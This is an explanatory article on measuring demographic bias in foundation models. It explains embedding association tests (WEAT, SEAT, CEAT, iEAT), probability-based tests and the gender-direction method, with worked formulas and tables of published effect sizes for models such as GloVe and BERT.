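# Measuring demographic bias in foundation models with embedding tests and classifiers

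## What is demographic bias in a foundation model, and where can it be measured?

Demographic bias in a foundation model is a systematic difference in how the model represents, describes or treats groups of people, such as women and men, or people of different races, ages or religions. A difference is systematic if it holds on average over many words, prompts or cases. Researchers look for it mainly with two kinds of methods. Embedding association tests measure whether the model's internal vectors for one group lie closer to certain ideas, such as careers or unpleasant words, than the vectors for another group do. Classifier-based methods instead use a second model to score the texts or images that the first one produces.

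### Models, embeddings and classifiers

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data, usually from the web, and that the developer or others then adapt to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021) introduced the term. Its examples were two language models, BERT and GPT-3, and CLIP, which links text with images. Training at this scale mostly doesn't use human labels. BERT, for instance, learned by filling in words blanked out of sentences, so any text could serve as training material. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) sorts current foundation models into four classes: language models, models that take in images or other media and answer in text, image generators, and video generators. Bias matters more in a foundation model than in a single-purpose program because, as Bommasani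 and colleagues point out, every system adapted from the model inherits its flaws. A search engine and a hiring tool built on the same model may therefore share the same associations.

An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, by which a model represents a word, a sentence or an image. In the simplest kind, each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to occur near it, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The GloVe vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text have 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million word forms. Newer models such as BERT compute a new vector each time a word occurs, so "nurse" has one embedding in a hospital report and another in "to nurse a grudge".

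The usual measure of how close two embeddings lie is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For example, in an invented two-dimensional space, "nurse" is (4, 3), "woman" is (3, 4) and "man" is (1, 0). "Nurse" and "woman" both have length 5, and their product is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For "nurse" and "man" it is 4/(5×1), or 0.80. The similarity of "nurse" to "woman" is therefore 0.16 higher than its similarity to "man".

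Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in a draft titled *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They concede that a cosine of, say, 0.80 between two word embeddings has no intuitive interpretation, and note that single words are noisy because many have several meanings. Their test therefore compares one set of words with another.

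A classifier is a model that assigns an item to a category, usually with a probability. Its developers train it on examples that people have labelled. A toxicity classifier, for example, learns from comments that readers have marked as abusive or harmless, and gives any new comment a score between 0 and 1. A large language model can do the same job when prompted to label text, and researchers then call it an LLM judge.

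A CLIP model is both a source of embeddings that researchers can test for bias and a classifier that they can apply to other models' images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced the original, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder place pictures and words in one shared space. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of each image with its own text and lower it for the more than a billion mismatched combinations in the batch. The trained model can sort pictures into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. The user writes out the candidate labels, embeds them, and picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's.

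### From a difference to a harm

Yang and colleagues give the idea of a systematic difference a compact form. Let X_A be prompts about group A and X_B prompts about group B, let f be the model, and let S be some score of its response, such as 1 if the response mentions nursing and 0 if it does not. The model is fair with respect to S if

E[S(f(X_A))] = E[S(f(X_B))]

and biased if the two averages differ. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, define group fairness in much the same way but tolerate a gap up to some small ε. Both definitions leave the choice of score to the researcher. A model can be even-handed in toxicity and lopsided in accuracy. It can also show no gap between women and men, and none between Black and white people, and still treat Black women worse than everyone else.

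An unequal WEAT score does not by itself show that an association is wrong. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, the published version of the WEAT paper, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) distinguish between associations that are morally neutral (flowers are pleasanter than insects), problematic (as with race or gender), or simply factual. The link between nurses and women is arguably factual. In the 2016 draft, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared the gender associations of 50 occupation words, including "nurse", with the share of women in each job in United States labour statistics, and found a correlation of 0.90. They reserve the word "prejudice" for harmful biases and argue that only its bad consequences distinguish a prejudice from other regularities, so an algorithm given only the regularities cannot identify it.

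Accuracy is only a partial defence, though. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) reports a regression that predicts occupational bias in embeddings from both the actual share of women in each job and crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female the job is. With both included, the ratings still predicted the bias (p < 10⁻⁵), but the employment shares no longer did (p > 0.2). The embeddings tracked people's beliefs about jobs more closely than actual employment. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016) observes that even a flattering link between women and "attractive" can lead to discrimination if it weakens the link between women and "professional".

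People disagree about what a fair model would look like, and data cannot settle the disagreement. One possible standard listed by Gallegos and colleagues requires a neutral word to be equally likely whatever the group, so "nurse" should follow "the woman worked as a" as often as it follows "the man worked as a". Another requires the model to reproduce the frequencies of some reference text. If women are nurses more often than men in that text, no model can meet both standards. The first standard suits a model used as a careers adviser, while the second suits a tool for studying old newspapers. Anyone who reports a bias score has chosen between these standards, often without saying so.

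Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm from demographic bias. A representational harm arises when a system depicts a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to acknowledge that it exists. A chatbot that makes every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man risks this kind of harm. An allocative harm (many papers write "allocational") arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups, as when a screening tool turns down qualified men for nursing posts. The distinction is not always clear. Gallegos and colleagues classify poorer performance on a group's dialect as a representational harm, but Bommasani and colleagues describe how it could deprive people of opportunities. If employers used speech recognition in job interviews, speakers of African American English whom it misunderstands would be at a disadvantage.

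Much of the research has been vague about which harm it measures. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, read 146 papers on bias in language processing and recorded the harm that motivated each one and the harm that its technique addressed. Thirty papers cited allocative harms as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them. Fifty cited stereotyping as a motive, and 58 offered a technique for it. Twenty-three gave a vague motive or none. Sixteen percent named both a representational harm, such as stereotyping, and a more distant allocative one. When the representational harm was stereotyping, the allocative one was usually an imagined effect on résumé filtering. Many of these papers used the distant harm to justify what they studied even when they did not measure it, and papers on embeddings were especially likely to do so.

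Blodgett and colleagues also found the phrase "racial bias" applied to different things: names that lie near unpleasant words in an embedding space, sentiment scores that shift when a name changes, and toxicity scores that rise for tweets in African American English. They argue that calling any of these biased is a moral judgement, and they ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. They also argue that representational harms are harmful in their own right, so researchers can study them without linking them to decisions about jobs or loans. The tally covers papers up to May 2020, but Gallegos and colleagues made the same complaint about research on large language models three years later.

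### One association, three places to measure it

If a model associates nurses with women, a researcher can look for that association in the model's embeddings, in the text or images it produces, and in the decisions people make with it.

A researcher can measure bias in the embeddings before the model is used for any task. For example, the researcher takes the vector for "nurse", averages its cosine similarity with a list of female words ("she", "woman", "sister") and subtracts its average similarity with a list of male words. A positive result means that "nurse" is more similar, on average, to the female words.

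In a model's output, the link appears as a pattern across many responses. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that completes one sentence as "The woman worked as a nurse" and its counterpart as "The man worked as a car salesman". One such pair is weak evidence, because language models usually choose words partly at random. Researchers therefore collect many completions for each gender, label them with a classifier, and compare the averages. Similarly, they can request several hundred pictures of a nurse from an image generator and use an image classifier to estimate how many show a woman.

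Measuring bias in a model's decisions requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose a hospital uses the model to shortlist applicants for nursing posts, and 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men apply. If the model shortlists 80 of the women and 65 of the men, it has wrongly rejected 20 women and 35 men. The gap of 15 percentage points is a gap in recall, the share of qualified people whom the system accepts. A standard called equality of opportunity requires this gap to be zero. A rival standard, predictive parity, compares precision, the share of shortlisted people in each group who are qualified. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) uses both measures, because which kind of error does more harm depends on the task. Men lose out in this example, but in a search for surgeons the same stereotype might count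 against women. The embedding score for "nurse" would be the same in both cases.

The main division is between intrinsic and extrinsic measures. An intrinsic measure is taken on a model's internal representations, as in the cosine comparison for "nurse". An extrinsic measure is taken on the model's outputs, errors or decisions in a task, which covers both the completed sentences and the shortlist. Measures of the probabilities that a model assigns to words fall between the two, for instance the probabilities of "he" and "she" in a sentence about a nurse with the pronoun left blank. Gallegos and colleagues note that some researchers instead call bias intrinsic when it is already present in the pretrained model and extrinsic when it arises as developers adapt the model to a task, regardless of how it is measured.

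Measuring bias in associations is different from measuring bias in allocation, even when both tests use the same names. The economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues looked up the same names in GloVe, found that the European American ones were closer to pleasant words, and presented this as a replication. To do so, they had to assume that closeness to pleasant words, a measure of association, stands in for an invitation to interview, a measure of allocation.

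Association tests remain attractive because they are easy to run. The flowers-and-insects test in the 2016 draft compares 50 words with 50 others, which requires only 2,500 cosines. It needs no task, labelled data or generated text, and anyone with the vectors and the word lists can repeat it. That convenience probably helps explain why 54 of the 146 papers in the survey by Blodgett and colleagues dealt with embeddings. But the researcher must have the vectors, which companies with closed models seldom release, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between WEAT scores and bias in applications.

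Classifiers need only a model's output, so *Fairness in Large Language Models* (2024) recommends measures on generated text for closed models. An existing classifier can also score millions of responses at little cost, far more than human readers could. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) says that such measures represent the bias in a model's output better than embeddings or word probabilities do, but that the scoring model may introduce its own biases.

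Neither embedding tests nor classifiers measure who gets hired. To find that out, a researcher needs a specific task, applicants whose qualifications someone has already judged, and a record of whom the system accepted. Collecting this data is slow and expensive, which is probably one reason so few of the papers that raised concerns about hiring measured it.

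## How does a word embedding association test work?

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), to word embeddings. The IAT infers how strongly a person associates two ideas from how quickly they sort words. WEAT uses cosine similarities between word embeddings instead of reaction times.

### The test for people

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with a thought experiment. Suppose a person has to say "hello" to every male face or name and "goodbye" to every female face or name, which is easy. If the experimenter then reverses the rule for names only, so that "hello" goes with male faces and female names, the person has to slow down to avoid mistakes. The size of the slowdown indicates how strongly the person associates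 the faces with the names.

The test uses two keys on a keyboard. In the version on flowers and insects, a participant first sorts flower names from insect names, then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Next the two tasks alternate, with flowers and pleasant words sharing one key and insects and unpleasant words the other. After some practice with the flower and insect keys swapped, the participant repeats the combined task, now with insects and pleasant words on the same key. Half of the participants did the two pairings in the opposite order. The 32 students in the experiment were on average 167 milliseconds faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words. Greenwald and colleagues converted the times to logarithms and divided the average difference, 0.234, by its standard deviation across the students, 0.173, to get an effect size, d, of 1.35. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect,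 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Psychologists dispute whether the IAT is a valid measure of an individual's attitudes. Cummins and Hussey calculated in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures* (2026) that a score of 0 on the race version has a 95% confidence interval from −0.38 to 0.38, or from moderate bias in one direction to moderate bias in the other. A critical review, *The Implicit Association Test*, found little or no evidence that the test measures an implicit attitude distinct from the one people report openly. Psychologists also question how well the test predicts behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009) pooled 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements or physiological responses, compared with 0.36 for people's own reports of their attitudes. Axt, Connor and colleagues noted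 in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) that meta-analyses still gave differing estimates. Because WEAT measures a body of text rather than a person, the imprecision of individual scores matters less for it than the doubt about prediction.

### From cosines to an effect size

WEAT uses four sets of words, one for each category in the IAT. The target sets, X and Y, represent the things under study, such as flowers and insects. The attribute sets, A and B, represent the qualities they may be associated with, such as pleasantness and unpleasantness. X and Y must have the same number of words. The null hypothesis is that X and Y do not differ in their relative similarity to A and B.

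The calculation starts with a single target word w. Its association is its average cosine similarity with the words in A, minus its average similarity with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)

As an invented example, let X be "engineer" and "programmer", Y "nurse" and "librarian", A "he" and "man", and B "she" and "woman". If "engineer" has cosines of 0.55 and 0.45 with the male words and 0.25 and 0.15 with the female words, its association is the difference between the two means, 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.20 for "programmer", −0.10 for "nurse" and 0.00 for "librarian". "Nurse" is slightly closer to the female words, and "librarian" is equally close to both.

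The test statistic adds up the associations in each target set and takes the difference:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − Σ_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B)

Here it is 0.50 − (−0.10) = 0.60. For the effect size, the averages replace the sums, and the standard deviation of all the target words' associations serves as the unit:

d = [mean_{x∈X} s(x, A, B) − mean_{y∈Y} s(y, A, B)] / std-dev_{w∈X∪Y} s(w, A, B)

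The average association is 0.25 for X and −0.05 for Y, a difference of 0.30. The four associations have an overall mean of 0.10, and their squared distances from it add up to 0.10. For the sample standard deviation, this sum is divided by three before taking the square root, which gives 0.183 and a d of about 1.64. For the population standard deviation, it is divided by four, which gives 0.158 and a d of about 1.90. Caliskan and colleagues do not specify which they use. Using the population version raises d by about 15% with four words, but by only about 1% with 50.

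This d differs from the usual effect size for two groups, which divides by the spread within each group. In the example, that spread is 0.07, so the usual formula would give 4.2. WEAT's standard deviation covers both sets together, so it grows as the sets move apart, which keeps d from ever exceeding 2.

### The permutation test

A large d could still be due to chance in how the target words are split between X and Y. WEAT checks this by pooling the target words, dividing them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculating the test statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a test statistic at least as large as the original.

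Four words allow only six equal splits. In the example, their statistics are 0.60, 0.20, 0.00, 0.00, −0.20 and −0.60. The observed split has the highest value, so p is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p possible with two words per set, so no pattern of cosines could reach the usual threshold of 0.05. (The published formula counts only splits with a strictly greater statistic, which would make p zero here. The accompanying description also counts equal ones, which is the sensible reading.) Eight words per set allow 12,870 splits and a minimum p of about 0.00008. With 25 per set there are about 126 trillion splits, so in practice a program samples them at random or uses an approximation.

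The test is also one-sided, so it can detect an association only in the direction the researcher predicted. Researchers still use WEAT in this form. For example, *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* applied it to Icelandic word embeddings. One of its tests, on sexual orientation or gender identity and success, had an effect size of −1.36 and a p-value of 0.83. The results table marks this as no bias detected, but a one-sided test could not have detected an effect in that direction, however strong it was.

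### Ten tests on web text

Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on GloVe vectors trained on web text. GloVe derives each vector from counts of the words that appear within ten words of the target, so two words can have similar vectors without ever occurring together. This is useful because direct counts of word pairs can mislead. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* points out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers seldom mention what they take for granted. A simple count would therefore associate nursing with men, but in the embeddings "nurse" is closer to "female".

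The word lists came from earlier psychological studies. The flowers include "aster", "clover" and "tulip", and the insects include "ant", "flea" and "bedbug". The pleasant words include "caress", "freedom" and "rainbow", and the unpleasant ones include "filth", "murder" and "vomit". The table compares the effect sizes in people with those in GloVe and in a second embedding, trained with a different method, word2vec, on a smaller corpus of about 100 billion words from Google News.

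| Target words | Attribute words | d, people | d, GloVe | d, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a résumé study | Pleasant / unpleasant (25 words each) | – | 1.50 | 1.24 |
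| The same groups, names from a résumé study | Pleasant / unpleasant (8 words each) | – | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

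All ten GloVe results are statistically significant and in the same direction as the human findings. The researchers chose IATs that concerned general social attitudes and had published word lists, so the results do not come from a random sample of human biases. Still, the gender results hardly changed between two embeddings built with different methods from different texts.

The results for names are less stable. The original race IAT used 50 names per group. Caliskan and colleagues dropped 18 African American names that were too rare in the web text, along with 18 randomly chosen European American names to keep the sets equal. The race effect fell from 1.41 in the web text to 0.58 in the smaller news corpus, where the effect for young and old people's names disappeared. The researchers attribute such differences to noise, because uncommon names occur too rarely in the news corpus to give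 reliable vectors. They also describe all the word2vec effects except the one for age as large, although 0.58 and 0.72 are only medium by the convention they cite.

The names in the résumé tests came from the field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan. The longer list of unpleasant words includes "jail" and "poverty", so part of the effect could reflect web pages about imprisonment and poverty among Black Americans, rather than hostile descriptions of them. The shorter list ("agony", "terrible", "horrible", "nasty", "evil", "war", "awful", "failure") has neither word. With the same names, it gave a smaller but still significant effect in both embeddings. The lists differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't show whether those two words caused the difference.

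### Why the two kinds of d are not comparable

The flower effect is 1.50 in the embedding and 1.35 in people, but the larger number doesn't mean the association is stronger in the embedding. Caliskan and colleagues warn that their p-values and effect sizes have an entirely different meaning from those of the IAT, because the "subjects" in WEAT are words, not people.

In the IAT, the standard deviation describes how much people differ. A d of 1.35 means that the average student's preference was large relative to that variation, and a small p-value is evidence that the preference extends beyond the students in the sample. In WEAT, the standard deviation describes how much words differ. A d of 1.50 means that the flower words and the insect words hardly overlap in their associations, and a small p-value means that randomly regrouping the same words would rarely separate them so well. Neither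 WEAT number shows how many of the people who wrote the web pages share the association. The embedding gives something like an average over all the writers, who do not represent any particular population, and it does not show how they vary.

The test on careers and families shows why comparing human and GloVe effect sizes directly could be misleading. The human d of 0.72 comes from about 39,000 people who took the test online, and the GloVe d of 1.81 comes from 16 first names. A d of 1.81 is close to the maximum of 2, so the male and female names were almost completely separate. That could happen even if the difference in cosines were small, as long as it was consistent.

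Caliskan and colleagues suggest that their results support the IAT, since a very different method reproduced its findings. The agreement makes it unlikely that the IAT results are merely a by-product of pressing keys. But it does not settle the dispute over whether the IAT measures individuals' own attitudes, because we would expect the same match with web text if reaction times reflected only people's familiarity with common associations in their culture.

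### A prejudice or a record of fact?

The same paper introduced a second test, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), to find out whether embeddings also contain accurate information about the world. It needs only one set of target words, each with a number attached, such as the percentage of women in an occupation. Each word gets the score

s(w, A, B) = [mean_{a∈A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b∈B} cos(w, b)] / std-dev_{x∈A∪B} cos(w, x)

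Each word's score is its WEAT association divided by the spread of its similarities to all the attribute words. A linear regression then tests whether the scores predict the real percentages.

This test produced the correlation of 0.90 between 50 occupation words and United States labour statistics. Each vector represents a single word, so the researchers shortened job titles such as "chemical engineer" to "engineer" and dropped those they could not shorten. They also tested 50 first names that both women and men have, such as "Kelly", "Taylor" and "Jordan". The results had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of women among people with each name in the 1990 census. Before that test, the researchers removed the fifth of the names whose vectors were least typical of names, because a word such as "Will" has the same vector whether it is used as a name or a verb.

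These correlations show that the embedding orders occupations and names much as the statistics do, but not that the size of each gap is right. An embedding that doubled every occupation's lean towards one gender would have exactly the same correlation.

Even an accurate association can produce a bad decision when a system uses a fact about a group to guess about one person. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". In their 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues report that Google Translate translated two Turkish sentences about a doctor and a nurse as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." For the 50 occupations, the system chose "he" for most and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of the occupation's vector predicted the choice almost perfectly.

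The draft recommends tailoring remedies to each application, because a link between gender and occupation that is harmful in hiring is useful for studying historical job advertisements. Narayanan similarly recommended in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots* that designers treat biases as part of the language and state explicitly which ones a system may act on.

The test on disease shows how hard it can be to tell fact from prejudice. It compares words for mental disease ("sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed") with words for physical disease, which include "cancer" and "virus". The embedding associates the first list more with words such as "brief" and "fleeting", and the second more with words such as "chronic". The draft presents this result as a replication of the stigma attached to mental illness, and raises the question of who should decide whether to correct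 the association. The result may reflect a stigma, or simply the fact that sadness usually passes sooner than cancer.

### The gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* measures gender bias differently, by looking for a single direction in the embedding space that represents gender. It starts from ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", or "daughter" and "son". Subtracting the male word's vector from the female word's gives a vector that points from male to female. The ten resulting vectors are not parallel, partly because some words have other meanings ("man" can be a verb or an exclamation). The paper combines them using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in a set of vectors. One direction accounts for most of the variation, and the paper uses it as the gender direction,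 g.

The cosine between g and any word is that word's gender score. To summarize the bias of an embedding, the researchers take a set N of words that should be neutral and average the absolute values of their scores:

DirectBias_c = (1/|N|) Σ_{w∈N} |cos(w, g)|^c

Taking absolute values prevents "nurse" and "captain" from cancelling each other out. The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. At 1 the measure is a plain average, and at 0 any departure from neutrality counts in full. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, with c equal to 1, the result was 0.08. This is not far above chance, since a vector pointing in a random direction in 300 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.05 with g.

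Stronger evidence comes from the order of the occupations. The researchers projected them onto the difference between "she" and "he", and found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" at the female end and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" at the male end. Ten crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female or male, and their judgements had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections. Projections from the news embedding and from a GloVe embedding of web text had a rank correlation of 0.81 with each other. Caliskan and colleagues compared their gender scores for occupations in word2vec and GloVe and found a similar figure, 0.86.

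This similarity is not surprising, because the two measures are closely related mathematically. If every vector has length 1, the cosine of two words is simply their product, and the WEAT association becomes

s(w, A, B) = w · (mean of A − mean of B)

With female words as A and male words as B, the bracket is a kind of gender direction, so WEAT, like DirectBias, projects each word onto a line from male to female. The methods differ in how they define the line and what they do with the projections. WEAT needs two target sets and expresses the gap between them in standard deviations. DirectBias needs only one set and keeps the original cosine scale, but its result doesn't show which gender each occupation is associated with.

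The gender direction can also help detect bias between two neutral words. In the news embedding, "receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football". To see how much of its similarity to "softball" comes from gender, the researchers removed the part of each vector that lies along g, rescaled the vectors to length 1 and compared them again. The similarity fell by 67%. Their method for reducing bias is based on applying a similar procedure to many words at once.

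All of this requires word pairs that differ in little besides gender. English has many of these, but no obvious equivalent for race. "Emily" and "Lakisha", for example, differ in much more than the group they suggest. WEAT needs only lists of words. Caliskan and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method does not require an algebraic definition of bias, which may not be possible for every kind of bias.

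## How are association tests carried over to language models and image-text models?

WEAT requires one vector for each word. GloVe provides that, but in a language model such as BERT, the vector for "nurse" depends on the sentence around it. BERT also computes a new version of the vector in each of its layers, or successive stages of processing (the smaller BERT has 12), and it splits many uncommon words, including first names, into pieces with a vector each. To run an association test on such a model, a researcher has to choose the sentences, the layer and a way to merge several vectors into one, which is called pooling. In published tests of BERT, the effect size for men and careers ranges from 0.08 to 1.13, depending on the method.

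### Template sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It puts each WEAT word into short sentences with almost no content of their own, such as "This is Katie.", "Adam is there." and "This is evil.", and applies WEAT's formulas to the vectors of the whole sentences. To represent a sentence, the researchers used the vector of the last word piece for GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, and the vector of a special marker at the start of every text for BERT.

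They tested seven encoders, the oldest of which averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. It reproduced the WEAT results, with effect sizes (d) of 1.56 for flowers and insects and 1.74 for male and female names with careers and families. BERT's effect sizes were 0.62 for flowers and insects, 0.08 for careers and families, and 0.05 for European American and African American names, and the last two were not significant.

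The newer models appeared less biased, but May and colleagues warned against concluding that they were, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none. The tests also gave inconsistent results. The mathematics and arts test should agree with the science and arts test, since both concern the same stereotype and use equally large word sets. Yet the p-values for the mathematics and science tests were 0.00001 and 0.14 in BERT, and 0.89 and 0.0001 in GPT. The researchers concluded that the sentences for one concept do not form a coherent group inside these models. Either the templates carry more meaning than intended, or cosine similarity is a poor way to compare such vectors.

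SEAT's p-values also need caution because each word appears in several templates. This makes the sets larger and tends to lower p, even though the number of different names stays the same. This may be why the sentence tests produced more significant results than the word tests, even though their effects were usually smaller.

A sentence vector also mixes the word of interest with the words around it. Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, therefore used the word's own vector from within the sentence. They argue that using sentence vectors underestimates bias, and they found racial bias strongly encoded in the word vectors.

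### Sampling many contexts

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped templates altogether. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) treats a word's many vectors as a population to sample from:

1. Collect sentences that contain the WEAT words from a large body of ordinary text. They used 500 million Reddit comments from 2014.
2. Run the sentences through the model and keep the vector of each WEAT word. For BERT, GPT and GPT-2 they took the top layer and, if the model had split the word, its last piece.
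3. Pick one vector at random for every word and calculate WEAT's d.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, which gives a distribution of effect sizes.
5. Combine them as a meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies.

The combined effect size is a weighted average:

CES = Σ v_i ES_i / Σ v_i, where v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²_between)

ES_i is the effect size in sample i, V_i is the variance within that sample, and σ²_between is the variance between samples. This is a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs between contexts. Guo and Caliskan calculate V_i as the squared standard deviation of the words' cosine associations, which is on a different scale from d. An ordinary meta-analysis would use the uncertainty of each study's effect size. If the cosines vary little, the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a plain average.

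| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments / weapons, pleasant / unpleasant | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European American / African American names, pleasant / unpleasant | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male / female names, career / family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Science / arts, male / female terms | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.26 | −0.16 |

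ELMo, a language model from 2018, had the largest effects and GPT-2 had the smallest. Guo and Caliskan suggest that the more a model adapts a word's vector to its context, the less of a general stereotype remains. But in the test, GPT-2 associated flowers with pleasantness barely more than insects, and weapons slightly more than musical instruments. Its low score for racial bias is therefore weak evidence that it had little racial bias.

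All the effects in the table are statistically significant, but with 10,000 samples almost any effect would be. Another of the race tests gave an effect of 0.02 in BERT with a p-value below 0.0000001. Such a p-value means that the average over contexts is probably not exactly zero. It doesn't show whether the split between the two sets of words is unusual, which is what WEAT's permutation test checks. The size of an effect also depends on the contexts used. When Guo and Caliskan gave all four models the same sentences, instead of drawing new ones for each, BERT's effect for careers fell from 0.92 to 0.41.

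### Probabilities instead of cosines

BERT learned by filling in blanks, so a researcher can measure an association by looking at how it fills them. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, give the model a sentence such as "___ is a programmer" and record the probability of "he". Since BERT may favour "he" in any sentence, they then blank out "programmer" too and record the probability again. The association is the logarithm of the ratio:

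log [ P("he" in "___ is a programmer") / P("he" in "___ is a ___") ]

The bias score for "programmer" is this value for "he" minus the same value for "she". Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.40 and "she" 0.05 in the first sentence, and 0.20 and 0.10 in the second. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their natural logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so the bias score is 1.39. Without the correction, the score would be 2.08, a third of which comes from BERT's higher baseline probability for "he". *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024), which adapts several bias tests to European languages, uses the corrected logarithm in place of the cosine and calculates an effect size much as WEAT does.

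Kurita and colleagues ran five WEAT tests on BERT with both measures. At the 0.01 level, none of the results were significant with cosines and all five were with probabilities. However, the tests differed in more than the measure. Many names made the templates ungrammatical or improbable, so for the probability test the researchers replaced them with common words such as "he", "she", "black" and "white". They also tested significance by regrouping the attribute words rather than the targets. The cosine test on race had little statistical power because only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary. Its effect size was larger than that of the probability test on race.

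The table collects the effect sizes that these methods give for BERT. The studies did not all use the same version of it.

| Method | Flowers / insects | European American / African American | Male / female and career / family |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT (whole sentence) | 0.62* | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| CEAT (sampled contexts) | 0.97* | 0.44* | 0.92* |
| Kurita and colleagues, cosine | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
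| Kurita and colleagues, probability | 0.87* | 0.89* | 1.13* |

An asterisk marks a result that its study reports as significant at the 0.01 level.

A single probability score is also hard to interpret. Kurita and colleagues found that 88.5% of the job titles in the thousand best-paid entries of a list of Maryland public employees were more strongly associated with "he". The same was true of 80% of a list of positive character traits and 79% of a list of negative ones. If both positive and negative traits are mostly associated with "he" even after the correction, zero is probably not a neutral point, and the difference between two words' scores is more informative than the sign of either.

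*The SAME score* (2022) points out that this test works only for models trained to fill in blanks, while cosine tests work for any embedding. GPT models predict the next word and cannot use the words after it. The approach remains common for blank-filling models. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes a variant by Nangia and colleagues for pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, such as the name of a group. This variant blanks out each of the shared words in turn and adds up the probabilities the model gives them.

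### Pictures, and pictures with words

Steed and Caliskan (2020) adapted WEAT to images in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. They replaced its four sets of words with four sets of images. Because no single pixel stands for a concept as the word "nurse" does, they pooled the model's output into one vector per image. The formulas of their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) are otherwise unchanged. They tested iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2, which learns by comparing altered copies of the same picture. Both models were trained on 1.2 million web images without using labels.

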